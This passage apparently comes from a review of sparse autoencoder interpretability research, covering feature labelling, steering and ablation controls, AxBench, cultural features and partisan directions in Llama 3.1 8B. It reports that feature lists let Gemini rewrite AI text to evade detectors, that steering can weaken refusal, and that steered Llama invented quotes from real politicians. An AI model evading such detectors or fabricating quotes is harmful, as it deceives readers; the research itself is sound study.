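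These examples show what turn-averaged features might add, but Der and colleagues picked them by hand from 316,000 turns to illustrate the contrast. The label about incorrect answers needs a further test. If the model usually gets these puzzles wrong, a feature for the puzzles themselves would have mostly wrong answers among its strongest examples and could receive the same label. To find out whether the feature detects errors, a researcher would have to test it on correct answers to the same puzzles.

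The researchers also compared the dictionaries on 2,000 new turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised each turn in 24 fields, including topic, tone, persona and certainty. It then read two lists of feature labels and chose the one that described the turn more completely. Turn-averaged features won 87.9% of comparisons on average, and 79.7% of those against token-level features ranked by maximum activation. An appendix gives 83.1% and 74.8% for what appears to be the same setting, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

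The result depends heavily on the judge. When the researchers wrote the start of Sonnet's reply, a common way to control the format, the average win rate fell to 49.1%, no better than guessing. With a smaller Claude model as the judge, the win rate was 82.7% with this technique and 62.7% without it. A measure that used no judge, based on the similarity between labels and summary fields, also favoured turn-averaged features over token-level features ranked by summed activations, but only by 0.663 to 0.647.

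Token-level features did better on another task, in which a judge read the labels for one turn and had to pick that turn out of ten. The judge succeeded 95.0% of the time with token-level features ranked by maximum and 73.9% with turn-averaged ones. Rare words are good for identifying a particular text, even if they describe its general character badly.

Turn-averaged features may describe turns better partly because of how they were labelled. The labelling model received whole turns for these features and passages with marked tokens for the others, so its labels for the turn-averaged features were more likely to cover tone and purpose. The study also covers only one model of modest size and has no human judges. Its comparison is only weak evidence that the features work for detection, because it tests whether lists of labels fit a turn, not how often each feature fires correctly. Averaging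 also loses order, so an answer that begins formally and ends with jokes may look mildly informal throughout.

### Comparing models and finding a learned phrase

To compare collections of texts, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses the features only to suggest hypotheses about how the collections differ. The researchers relabel the most promising features, and an LLM judge checks the responses for each proposed property. The reported frequencies come from the judge, so they avoid some of the errors in the features and their labels.

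The researchers applied this method to the answers that five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, gave to 1,000 chat prompts. They looked for features that fired in more answers with each generation. The judge confirmed that newer models more often gave nuanced explanations that acknowledged trade-offs. Starting with GPT-4.1, models also offered follow-ups tailored to the user.

They also searched for pairs of features, one in the prompt and one in the answer, that occurred together more often in newer models. One pair linked role-play prompts with answers that described objects as if they were people. To check this link, they generated 185 new role-play prompts. The judge found that the habit increased across model generations, with GPT-5 showing it almost every time.

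These results support the claim that the newer models' answers contain more of certain properties. They are not evidence about features inside the OpenAI models, since Llama produced all the activations. Length could also explain part of the trend. If newer models write longer answers, both the features and the judge have more text in which to detect a trade-off or an offer of further help.

The same kind of search found an odd phrase in the training data of Tulu 3, an open chat model based on Llama 3.1 8B. For two features i and j, the researchers computed a measure of association called normalised pointwise mutual information:

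NPMI = ln(p_ij / (p_i p_j)) / (−ln p_ij)

Here p_i and p_j are the shares of examples in which each feature fires, and p_ij is the share in which both do. The NPMI is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. For example, if a maths feature fires on 10% of prompts and a "hope" feature on 2% of responses, they would occur together in 0.2% of examples by chance. If they occur together in 1.5%, the NPMI is about 0.48. The researchers ignored pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet", because those associations are obvious.

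In a sample of 10,000 training examples, features for maths, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompt were associated with features for "hope" in the response. The researchers read the examples and found maths solutions containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that had generated the data. A language model that searched the same data directly for correlations missed the association.

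The researchers then gave Tulu 3 new prompts to see when it used the phrase. It used the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and this pattern partly held for coding problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same base model, never used it. The experiment shows that properties of the prompt affect what Tulu 3 writes, but not that any feature influences the output, because the researchers changed the prompts and not the model's activations. They used the features to find a pattern that nobody had thought to look for.

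### Recurring habits in generated books

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, studied the writer itself. They trained Ministral 3 14B, an open base model, on about 6,000 public-domain books so that it would plan and write books from a prompt. They then trained a dictionary of 82,944 features on its activity, with 64 active per token, and searched it for recurring writing habits in five stages:

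1. A language model proposed labels for patterns in 3,600 generated samples. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 1,632 labels.
2. A language model marked the words that expressed each label. The researchers looked for features that fired on or near those words, using several other signals to rank them.
3. A language model renamed each candidate on the basis of the passages in which it fired.
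4. The researchers tested whether the feature affected the model's preference between two possible next tokens, such as one that suggests conflict and one that suggests peace.
5. They examined the activations around each tested token and rejected features that mainly followed formatting or other unrelated patterns.

Starting with labels drawn from the generated text makes the search less dependent on the researchers' ideas about fiction. The search can still miss patterns that the model doesn't label. The renaming stage matters because several labels often led to the same feature, and the passages sometimes supported a narrower description than any of those labels.

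Six habits remained. The support score in the table is how much ablating a feature reduces the model's preference for the expected token, measured as a difference in logits.

| Habit | Tests | Mean support score | Tests in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conflict | 24 | 0.847 | 79% |
| Immediate threat | 24 | 0.527 | 83% |
| Investigation of a hidden truth | 32 | 0.142 | 62% |
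| Survival at a cost | 64 | 0.138 | 61% |
| Secret or uncanny discovery | 32 | 0.018 | 44% |
| General explanatory prose (several features) | 216 | 0.016 | 53% |

The high-stakes feature had its largest effect on the choice between conflict and peace. Its score of 1.42 means that removing the feature divided the odds of the conflict token over the peace token by about four. There is evidence of both detection and influence for the two features at the top of the table, but the evidence of influence covers only single tokens. The tests don't show that either feature makes a whole chapter more dramatic.

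The evidence for the other habits is weaker. A feature with no effect would point in the expected direction about half the time, and would do at least as well as the hidden-truth feature about one time in nine. The "secret or uncanny" feature even favoured romance over conspiracy. Zierstek and colleagues acknowledge that its effects are mixed and that the explanatory group doesn't behave like a single concept. For these two, the results support detection at most.

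The paper's main text reports no random control, so even for the stronger results it is unclear how much ablating a random active feature would change the same preferences. The paper also describes its method as adding a feature's direction, but reports the effect of removing it. The pipeline doesn't compare how often a habit occurs in the generated books and in human fiction, so it can't show that the model overuses dramatic conflict.

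### A detector of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text can affect students and job applicants, but the decisions of the most accurate ones usually come without an explanation. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built detectors whose decisions are based on labelled features. They took each feature's maximum activation over a document at four layers of Gemma 2 2B and trained a sparse logistic probe on these maxima. They kept only features whose labels passed a form of simulation test, which required a rank correlation above 0.7 between predicted and actual activation levels on 50 documents.

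The training set contained about 610,000 documents written by people and by 41 language models. The table gives AUCs for documents from the same source as the training data and for two harder test sets, COLING and RAID.

| Detector | Same source | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar and punctuation statistics | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Gemma fine-tuned as a detector, no dictionary | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
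| Ordinary Gemma, public dictionaries | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| Ordinary Gemma, dictionaries adapted to the task | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, adapted dictionaries | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |

The fine-tuned detector was nearly perfect on familiar documents but did much worse on the COLING test set, where features from ordinary Gemma generalised better. This is consistent with the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, who found no general advantage for probes on features, because they compared those probes with plain probes on the same model's raw activity, while the table compares features with a fine-tuned model. A plain probe on ordinary Gemma might have generalised just as well as the features.

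On a collection of academic peer reviews, every detector the researchers trained had an AUC of about 1. This suggests that something other than writing style separates the groups, and the features help show what. One feature fires on double colons after bold headings, which appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Another fires on opening square brackets, in 22,541 reviews by Llama and 7 by people. One feature that indicated a human author fires on "see" used to refer to another passage, in 42,744 reviews by people and 755 by AI.

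A detector that relied on the colons and brackets would fail if a different prompt or text format removed them, which could happen. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting habit is still a fair clue if a model has it in every context. The labels at least let a person see the habit and decide whether to exclude it.

To test whether the labels describe what the detectors rely on, the researchers asked Gemini to rewrite documents to remove one feature at a time. They compared the change in the detector's score with the importance it had assigned to that feature. The rank correlations were 0.69 to 0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 for the more varied documents. In another test, Gemini tried to make AI-written documents look human. It changed at most 8.7% of the verdicts when simply asked to do this, but 60% to 100% when given a list of the active features and three rounds of rewriting.

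The tests support the claims that the features detect differences between these human and AI texts and that they influence the detector's verdict. The tests don't show that GPT-4o has a feature for double colons or that such a feature influences its writing. For the version built on fine-tuned Gemma, the activations do concern the system under study, because that system itself processes the texts.

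The labels can still give a misleading reason for a verdict. In an informal check, the researchers turned some labels into exact search patterns and compared the matches with the features' activations. About half the labels matched almost perfectly, but the rest also matched text where the feature didn't fire. For example, a label might name a word when the feature fires on that word only after one particular other word. Someone who challenged a verdict could then remove the named word everywhere it doesn't follow that other word without changing the score.

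## Testing whether a feature changes what the model writes

A democracy feature can be active wherever democracy comes up in a model's answers without affecting what the model writes. To find out whether it has an effect, researchers ablate or steer the feature and compare the resulting text with what the model writes without the intervention.

### The two interventions

Let x be the vector for one token, x′ the dictionary's reconstruction of it, and e = x − x′ the reconstruction error. To ablate feature i, researchers subtract its term from the reconstruction and put the error back:

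x_ablated = (x′ − z_i d_i) + e = x − z_i d_i

Ablating feature i while keeping the reconstruction error e removes only that feature's contribution from the vector. Without e, the model would receive the reconstruction instead of its original activations, and its output could change even with no feature removed. On tokens where the feature is inactive, z_i is zero, so ablation has no effect.

Steering adds the decoder direction, rescaled to length 1, at a strength α that the researcher chooses:

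x_steered = x + α d_i / ‖d_i‖

Here ‖d_i‖ is the norm (length) of d_i, so α is the length of the added vector. Researchers also steer along directions that don't come from a dictionary, such as a partisan direction. *Steering LLMs?* uses a variant called clamping, which sets the feature's activation to a fixed value c on every token, so x becomes x + (c − z_i) d_i. Clamping to zero is the same as ablation.

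A coefficient such as 200 means little unless researchers also report the norms of the decoder direction and of x. If decoder directions have norm 1 in one dictionary and 0.1 in another, adding 200 times a direction moves x by 200 in the first case and by 20 in the second. A change of 20 is large if x has norm 100 and small if it has norm 1,000.

In experiments on following instructions, Xie used a weight of 2 for difference-of-means vectors and 200 for features. A difference-of-means vector is the model's average activity on texts with a concept minus its average on texts without it. This vector keeps its original length, so if its length was 100 and the feature's was 1, both steered the model equally strongly. Xie also typically rescales the model's activity vector to its original length after steering, so even a huge weight can change only its direction.

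Other papers define strength differently. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the feature's highest recorded activation by a factor. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) instead multiplies the strongest activation of any feature on the prompt. *Steering LLMs?* clamps features to values between 100 and 575. Reporting the length of the push as a share of the length of x would make these strengths easier to compare.

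### Necessary and sufficient

Ablation removes the feature to test whether the model's output depends on it. If answers about elections lose their democratic ideas while answers about cooking stay the same, the feature was contributing to the answers about elections. If nothing changes, the feature may still have contributed, because another feature may carry the same information, as happens when a concept splits across several features, or a later layer may compute it again.

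Steering tests whether activating a feature is enough to change what the model writes. If adding the feature's direction to the model's activations makes it mention democracy in a bread recipe, the direction can cause such writing. But this does not show that the feature contributed when the model wrote about democracy without steering. Suppose the feature's activation normally lies between 2 and 20, and the effect appears only at 200. At that strength, the later layers are responding to a vector unlike any they process in ordinary writing.

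Arad and colleagues describe a feature at layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that fires on the word "primary" and promotes forms of it. Moderate steering with this feature had no visible effect on the subject of the text, but strong steering made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary".

Words the model writes under steering also become part of its context, so once steering has made it write "democracy", it may stay on that subject after the steering stops. Xie found that steering at constant strength often led the model to repeat a single word, and therefore let the steering fade within eight or nine tokens on maths problems. Steering then worked much like adding a guiding word to the prompt.

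Giving a steered answer's opening words to an unsteered model shows how much of the steering effect comes from those words. When Xie steered a model towards JSON with a difference-of-means vector, every answer began with "fastjson". Adding "fastjson" to the prompt worked less well than the vector, so the vector did more than choose the opening word.

### Controls

A change in the text can have causes other than the concept. Each of these controls rules out one of them.

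- **Matched random features** rule out general disturbance as the cause. They should match the chosen features in number and in how often they fire. In a dictionary with 32,768 features and 64 active per token, the average feature is active on only 0.4 tokens of a 200-token answer. Ablating a random feature will therefore usually do nothing, and almost any frequent feature will look important beside it. Arad and colleagues compared their selection with ten random sets of equal size, which matches number but not frequency. For steering, the pushes should also have the same length.
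- **A sweep of strengths** rules out a result that holds at only one lucky setting. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept. With every method, stronger pushes made the answers follow the instructions less well. They chose the best strength on five instructions and reported the score on five others.
- **Unrelated prompts** rule out two things. Steering on a question about bread shows that the prompt did not supply the concept, and ablation on the same question shows whether the intervention does general damage.
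- **Fluency scores** keep broken text from counting as success. Arad and colleagues counted how often a text contained the feature's promoted tokens, a measure on which "hair hair hair" beats a sensible sentence about hair. They therefore excluded strengths that produced more than three such tokens per text on average, and also took into account how improbable another model found the text. An LLM judge can make a similar mistake if it reads incoherent text as a character's confusion.
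- **Blinded judges** cannot favour the answers they expect to be better. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, showed their LLM judges each question and answer but not the information the model had received. The judges also need checking against people, and here they agreed with about 86% of 105 human judgements.
- **A prompt or a difference-of-means vector** shows whether the dictionary adds anything to a simpler method.

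In Xie's tests, the model produced valid JSON in 97.56% of cases with the difference-of-means vector, but in only 43.9% with the best single feature, which was worse than the 67.07% from adding the word "JSON" to the prompt. For lowercase text, two features reached 91.11% and 92.22%, close to the vector's 95.56% and above the 80% from a plain instruction. Neither feature's label was obviously connected to lowercase.

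### AxBench and the replies

AxBench compares methods on concepts taken from Neuronpedia's labels, with 500 concepts for each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the models ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with the concept. An LLM judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), responded to the instruction (I) and read as fluent text (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

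S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer rated zero on any part scores zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept as its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
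| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small number of extra weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering the model toward it.

Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE steering in the table. Methods that detected a concept well did not always steer well. The linear probe was among the best detectors but was the worst steering method in the table. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept in labelled examples raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

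Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic labels explain at least part of the low SAE score. If a feature for voting is labelled "politics", for instance, steering it would produce text about voting, and the judge might give that text a low concept score.

Arad and colleagues blame the choice of features. They propose an output score, which measures how much a feature raises its own promoted tokens. On a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", they take the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most and find the one that ranks highest in the model's predictions. If it has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

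P = (1 − r/V) p

and the output score is P with the feature strongly amplified minus P without the intervention. In Gemma 2, features with high output scores were mostly in later layers. Features in early layers tended instead to fire on the same tokens that they promoted. Few features did both, and those that did could steer towards a neighbouring word. A feature for "contact", for instance, made the model write about "lenses".

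They then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B, dropping features with low output scores. The last three rows come from the original study.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
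| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The selected features score close to the trained methods but only about half as high as a prompt. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.470, but three quarters of that rise appeared when Arad and colleagues repeated the test without selecting features. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may be the reason. The other methods might also have scored higher if rerun. The selected average also leaves out concepts whose features failed the cutoff, while the averages for the other methods include them.

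Selecting features by output score is a reasonable way to find ones that steer the model, but it favours concepts that have characteristic words. A feature that makes text more narrative without promoting any particular token could have a low output score.

*Steering LLMs?* supports the explanation based on labels. It labeled Gemma features by matching them with the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering scored close to LoRA on several of the sites, though below prompting. Selecting features without the output score made only a modest difference. But the tags were simpler than Neuronpedia's labels, and prompting also improved with them, so some of the gain probably came from easier concepts. The paper still describes feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for research than for products.

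Features that detect a behaviour well are a reasonable place to start, but the best detector may not be the best feature to steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing features only by their statistical association with a behaviour gives suboptimal steering. Features whose directions were close to a probe's steered about equally well, so the paper suggests including the other features that a concept is split across.

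A dictionary can also improve a difference-of-means vector. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept only the features that differed most between texts with and without a concept, then computed the vector from the filtered activity. They measured the net share of answers that steering changed as intended. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best filtered vector raised this share from 16% to 26% for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but lowered it from 34% to 32% for refusal. Each test had only 50 prompts, so two percentage points are one answer, and taking the best of four filter sizes makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

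### Interpretability and steering

*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, tested whether dictionaries with better feature labels are also better for steering. If they were, researchers could choose a dictionary by its interpretability score. The team trained 90 dictionaries on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each dictionary, they measured the detection score of the labels and used the AxBench method to measure how well 100 of the features steered the model.

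They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of dictionaries that both rankings put in the same order. Without ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The result was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419), so the more interpretable dictionary also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The relation was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.543 with about 50 active features per token, and disappeared in the least sparse ones.

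Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. Unlike the output score, this measure does not depend on which tokens the feature promotes.

| Features used for steering | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
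| Selected by change in token probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new measure beat the output score by 41%, 37% and 13%. The paper's abstract reports a 52.52% improvement, but that figure is the average difference between the two measures' percentage gains over no selection. In one design for Gemma 2 9B, the new measure did worse, reaching only 0.143 compared with 0.389 for the output score. Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of features and kept the one that steered best for each dictionary, which may have inflated the scores.

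After this selection, τ fell to 0.082, which is not clearly different from zero. An interpretability score is therefore a poor guide to which dictionary has the best features for steering. However, the study compares whole dictionaries, so it does not show whether accurately labelled features steer better than badly labelled ones in the same dictionary.

### Testing an abstract concept

Most features that steer well in these tests promote a few recognisable words. Culture is harder to test because it includes customs and expectations that a text can follow without naming them. Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that respond selectively to particular cultures and report three results:

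1. The features responded consistently when the wording or the task format changed.
2. Ablating them made the model worse specifically at tasks that depend on culture.
3. Steering along their directions systematically changed the cultural knowledge in the output.

Zou and colleagues conclude that the features are necessary for cultural reasoning and sufficient to change what the model generates. They also conclude that models store cultural knowledge separately from surface wording.

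In a question from Arif and colleagues, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the documented custom is to open it later. If every paraphrase of the question contains the word "Indonesia", a feature for the country's name will pass the first test. To rule this out, some versions should mention only Jakarta or identify the country indirectly.

If the model no longer describes the custom after the feature is ablated, a researcher should check whether it can still name Indonesia's capital. If it can't, the feature may represent the country as a whole and not its customs. When steering with the feature, the researcher should use a prompt that doesn't mention the country. If the host in the model's answer puts the present aside, that is evidence that the feature affects cultural reasoning. An answer that only mentions batik shows just that the subject changed.

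A feature that seems to represent a culture could instead represent a language. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) examined this problem in neurons. Ablating culture-specific neurons made culturally relevant text much harder for the model to predict, while ablating random neurons had a negligible effect. Neurons specific to culture but not to language accounted for about 76% of the effect, which leaves a nontrivial overlap with language.

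A feature's effect on what a model writes can usefully be compared with the effect of a prompt. Arif and colleagues tested models on 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. Adding a sentence that named the country raised the share of open answers that fitted the local custom from 43.7% to 58.2% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 40.4% to 63.2% in Gemma 3 12B. A cultural feature that improved Llama's answers to the same questions by less than 14.5 percentage points would be less effective than that sentence. With the country named, Llama chose the right option in 75.6% of multiple-choice questions, so a multiple-choice test would overstate how often it follows the custom in its own writing.

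The same study shows how misleading a quick measure can be. Arif and colleagues gave the models a false claim about a custom, such as that Indonesians open presents immediately, and then blocked some attention heads, the separate units within an attention module, from reading it. They used 200 scenarios to choose eight heads in each model by their effect on a margin score, then tested those heads on 400 other scenarios.

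| Share of answers that resisted the false custom | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| No heads blocked | 18.0% | 14.2% |
| Eight random heads | 20.5% | 13.0% |
| Eight selected heads | 46.5% | 23.5% |
| All heads in the same group of layers | 47.0% | 59.0% |

The random heads had little effect, so disturbance alone does not explain the results for the selected heads. But in Gemma, the eight heads accounted for 57% of the whole group's effect when measured by the margin score, and about a fifth when measured in the written answers. Effects on single-token preferences, such as those Zierstek and colleagues measured for writing habits, may shrink in the same way when the model writes a full answer.

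The model's default culture also affects what an intervention can show. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) uses SAE features to find such defaults and steer away from them. Arif and colleagues found that naming the United States changed the models' internal activity less than naming any other country, because the models already defaulted to an American setting. Steering with a feature for American customs might therefore change very little, even if the feature influences most of the model's ordinary answers, so ablation would be the better test.

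## Political features in Llama and Gemma

Partisanship is one of the few political concepts that researchers have traced from labelled texts to features to changes in the output. Wendy Tam, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, did this for Llama 3.1 8B in two papers from 2026. The first, *The Amplifying Mirror*, looks for partisanship in Instruct, the chat version of the model. The second, *The Neutral Mask*, compares Instruct with the base model. Another group has counted political features in Llama and Gemma, and others have studied political views with probes alone.

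### Probes trained on voting records

Political scientists often place members of Congress on a line from liberal to conservative using DW-NOMINATE, a score calculated from their votes. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three chat models to write in the voice of different lawmakers. They then trained probes to predict each lawmaker's score from the activity of individual attention heads. The most predictive heads were mostly in the middle layers. Strengthening the learned directions while a model wrote moved its text to the left or right.

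*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) tests whether such directions also affect other tasks. The directions carried over well to judging whether a text is biased, but less well to simulating how people vote. Zhang concludes that models represent ideology in several partly separate ways.

The prompts used to train Zhang's probes include the lawmaker's name, so a probe could learn to recognise famous Republicans and Democrats without learning anything about their opinions. Zhang (2026), a master's thesis with the same main title, reports that the direction also responds to political cues in images, and interprets this as a sign of one shared dimension of ideology. This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the earlier conclusion. Some of the images are official portraits, and a model may recognise a famous face as easily as a name.

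A single left-right axis also merges political concepts that researchers may want to separate. To reduce this confusion, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) learned vectors for narrower concepts in eight open models in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*.

### A partisan direction in Llama

Tam used congressional tweets because voting records don't show how partisans talk. The 190,491 tweets date from September 2016 to February 2023. When asked directly, Instruct named the author's party correctly for 64.4% of them. Many tweets, such as the "Happy Festivus" that Senator Rand Paul posts every December, don't indicate the author's party.

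Tam then trained a logistic probe at each of the 32 layers. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14, and reached 0.945 at the end. Tam chose layer 18 for the interventions because the direction was stable there and enough layers remained for a change to affect the output.

At layer 18, the probe's direction separates the two parties' tweets with an AUC of 0.945 and a Cohen's d of 1.94. On tweets not used to train the probe, the AUC is 0.935. Tam does not report keeping each member's tweets together in that split. If the same members appear on both sides, the score may partly reflect personal habits, such as a favourite hashtag.

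The difference-of-means vector at the same layer reached only 0.715. Tam infers that partisanship takes up more than one dimension, but the gap between 0.715 and 0.945 does not show this, because the probe is also a single direction. The gap could come from noise that the probe removes and the difference-of-means vector keeps. In an invented example, each tweet has two numbers, the party signal plus noise and that same noise alone. The party averages differ only in the first number, so the difference-of-means vector picks up the signal with all its noise. A probe can subtract the second number from the first and recover the signal exactly.

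### Features behind the direction

To find the themes behind this direction, Tam trained sparse autoencoders on the same activity. The first ones used an L1 penalty and reconstructed the activity well, but they were not sparse, with more than 27,000 of their 32,768 features active on an average input. Tam then switched to TopK autoencoders with 64 active features.

A probe on the TopK code reached an AUC of 0.911 at layer 18, compared with 0.935 for the raw activations. The gap had almost closed by the last layer, where both reached about 0.94. Tam therefore thinks later layers concentrate partisanship in fewer features.

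Tam then read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the ten features with the largest weights in the party probe. Five of the ten had a recognisable political theme. All 30 tweets for feature 9036 were by Republicans and attacked the administration over subjects such as the IRS (the tax authority), immigration enforcement and censorship. All 30 for feature 19268 were by Democrats, and Tam described their theme as voting rights and democracy. The tweets for the other three political features split 30 to 0, 29 to 1 and 28 to 2 between the parties.

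The remaining five were harder to interpret. Feature 7612 fires on angry rhetoric from both parties, with a split of 16 to 14, and Tam attributes its high rank to how much its activation varies. A large weight can also mean that a feature corrects for another one, so the ranking alone does not identify partisan features. The party counts are better evidence, but they cover only the strongest activations, and Tam gives no AUC for any single feature.

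### Steering along the partisan direction

Tam next intervened at layer 18 while Instruct responded to 150 prompts on contested issues. Ablation removed the part of the activity along the probe's direction, and amplification pushed the activity towards one party or the other. Both interventions used the whole direction, so this experiment is not evidence that feature 19268, or any other single feature, influences the output.

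In some answers, the model reversed its position. When asked to continue a sentence about Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, it praised the proposal after a push to the left and condemned it after a push to the right. Other answers changed mainly in style. The model also invented statements and attributed them to real politicians and commentators, usually ones from the side it was pushed towards. Tam considers these invented statements the most harmful result, because readers would find them believable and hard to check.

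*The Amplifying Mirror* prints answers to ten prompts, and several of them don't fit the intended direction:

- **Repealing Obamacare.** The model opposed repeal after both pushes. Tam counts this as a change of style.
- **Adding seats to the Supreme Court.** Democrats were the ones proposing this. After the push to the left, the model invented a warning against it by Barack Obama. After the push to the right, it called the idea a power grab by Trump but then argued that the Constitution allows it.
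- **The biggest challenge for young people.** After the push to the right, the model wrote about affordable housing and jobs that pay a living wage, which are more typical concerns of the left.
- **Which car to buy.** After the push to the right, the model recommended electric and hybrid cars, starting with a Tesla. After the push to the left, it recommended a Honda CR-V. Tam describes this prompt as unaffected.

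The effects of ablation were also uneven. It produced a neutral biography of Bernie Sanders but a conservative criticism of Medicare for All. The ablated model also called adding seats to the Supreme Court a disaster for democracy. Tam describes that answer as left-leaning, although mainly Republicans took this position.

Tam offers three possible reasons why some lean remains after ablation. The model may have a general lean that is not confined to one direction, partisanship may have further dimensions, or later layers may restore what ablation removed. The printed examples don't include answers without intervention, so a reader can't tell how much ablation changed the answers.

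The experiment had no random control and no blind coding, and Tam does not report how many of the 150 prompts changed as expected. The claim that the changes are systematic therefore depends on the printed examples. In a simple blind test, raters could read both steered answers to each prompt and guess which one was steered to the left. Guessing at random would give about 75 correct answers out of 150, and 88 or more would be hard to explain by luck.

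Tam also argues that models infer a user's party and adjust their answers to match. None of these experiments tests that, because the prompts contain no information about a user and Tam changes the activity directly.

### The base model and Instruct

In the second study, Tam gave both versions of Llama 84 prompts about contested issues, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. For each prompt, Tam computed a partisan score, x·ω, where x is the layer 18 vector and ω is the direction of the first study's probe. Positive scores are on the Republican side. For comparison, Democratic tweets average −0.086 and Republican tweets 0.080.

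| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.500 | 1.253 | 0.101 | 0.235 |
| Instruct | −0.011 | 0.388 | 0.169 | 0.070 |

The base model's output often favored one side, but not always the same side. It described abortion access as a right and Medicare for All as a disaster. When a prompt mentioned the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the model continued the text as if the foundation were writing it. Tam reports that Instruct's answers to all 84 prompts were balanced.

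The abstract attributes the difference to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF, because it covers everything Meta did to turn the base model into Instruct, including teaching it to follow instructions. Tam warns that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship, because the probe was trained on Instruct's activity.

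Other studies have found that language models lean left. Tam points out that those studies usually make the model agree or disagree with a statement, whereas these prompts let it present both sides.

### How formal text scores as Republican

Instruct's mean score of 0.169 is about twice that of the average Republican tweet, although its answers favour neither party. To find out why, Tam split the score into the parts of the dictionary's reconstruction:

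x·ω = b·ω + Σ z_i (d_i·ω) + e·ω

Here b is the decoder's constant vector, the sum covers the active features, and e is the reconstruction error. Averaged over the 84 prompts, the three terms are 0.114, 0.041 and 0.013, or 68%, 24% and 8% of the total. They add up to 0.168 because of rounding.

The largest term, 0.114, is the same for every prompt, so it cannot reflect anything Instruct does with a particular question. On the published figures, it also can't be the average position of the congressional tweets, as Tam interprets it, because that average must lie between the two party averages, −0.086 and 0.080. The constant vector can differ from the average of the training data because the features can have a negative total on a typical tweet and cancel part of it. Tam's main point, that about two thirds of the "Republican" score comes from a constant in the dictionary, still holds. A different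 dictionary could divide the same 0.169 differently.

The feature term is what remains after a near tie. On each prompt, about 34 active features push towards the Republican side by a combined 0.232, and about 30 push towards the Democratic side by 0.191. That leaves 0.041, and Tam attributes 79.4% of it to feature 32143. The feature has a mean activation of 1.2 and an alignment with ω of 0.027, so it adds about

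1.2 × 0.027 ≈ 0.032

to the score. The 79.4% sounds large because the other contributions nearly cancel. The same 0.032 is only 14% of the total Republican push and 19% of the whole score.

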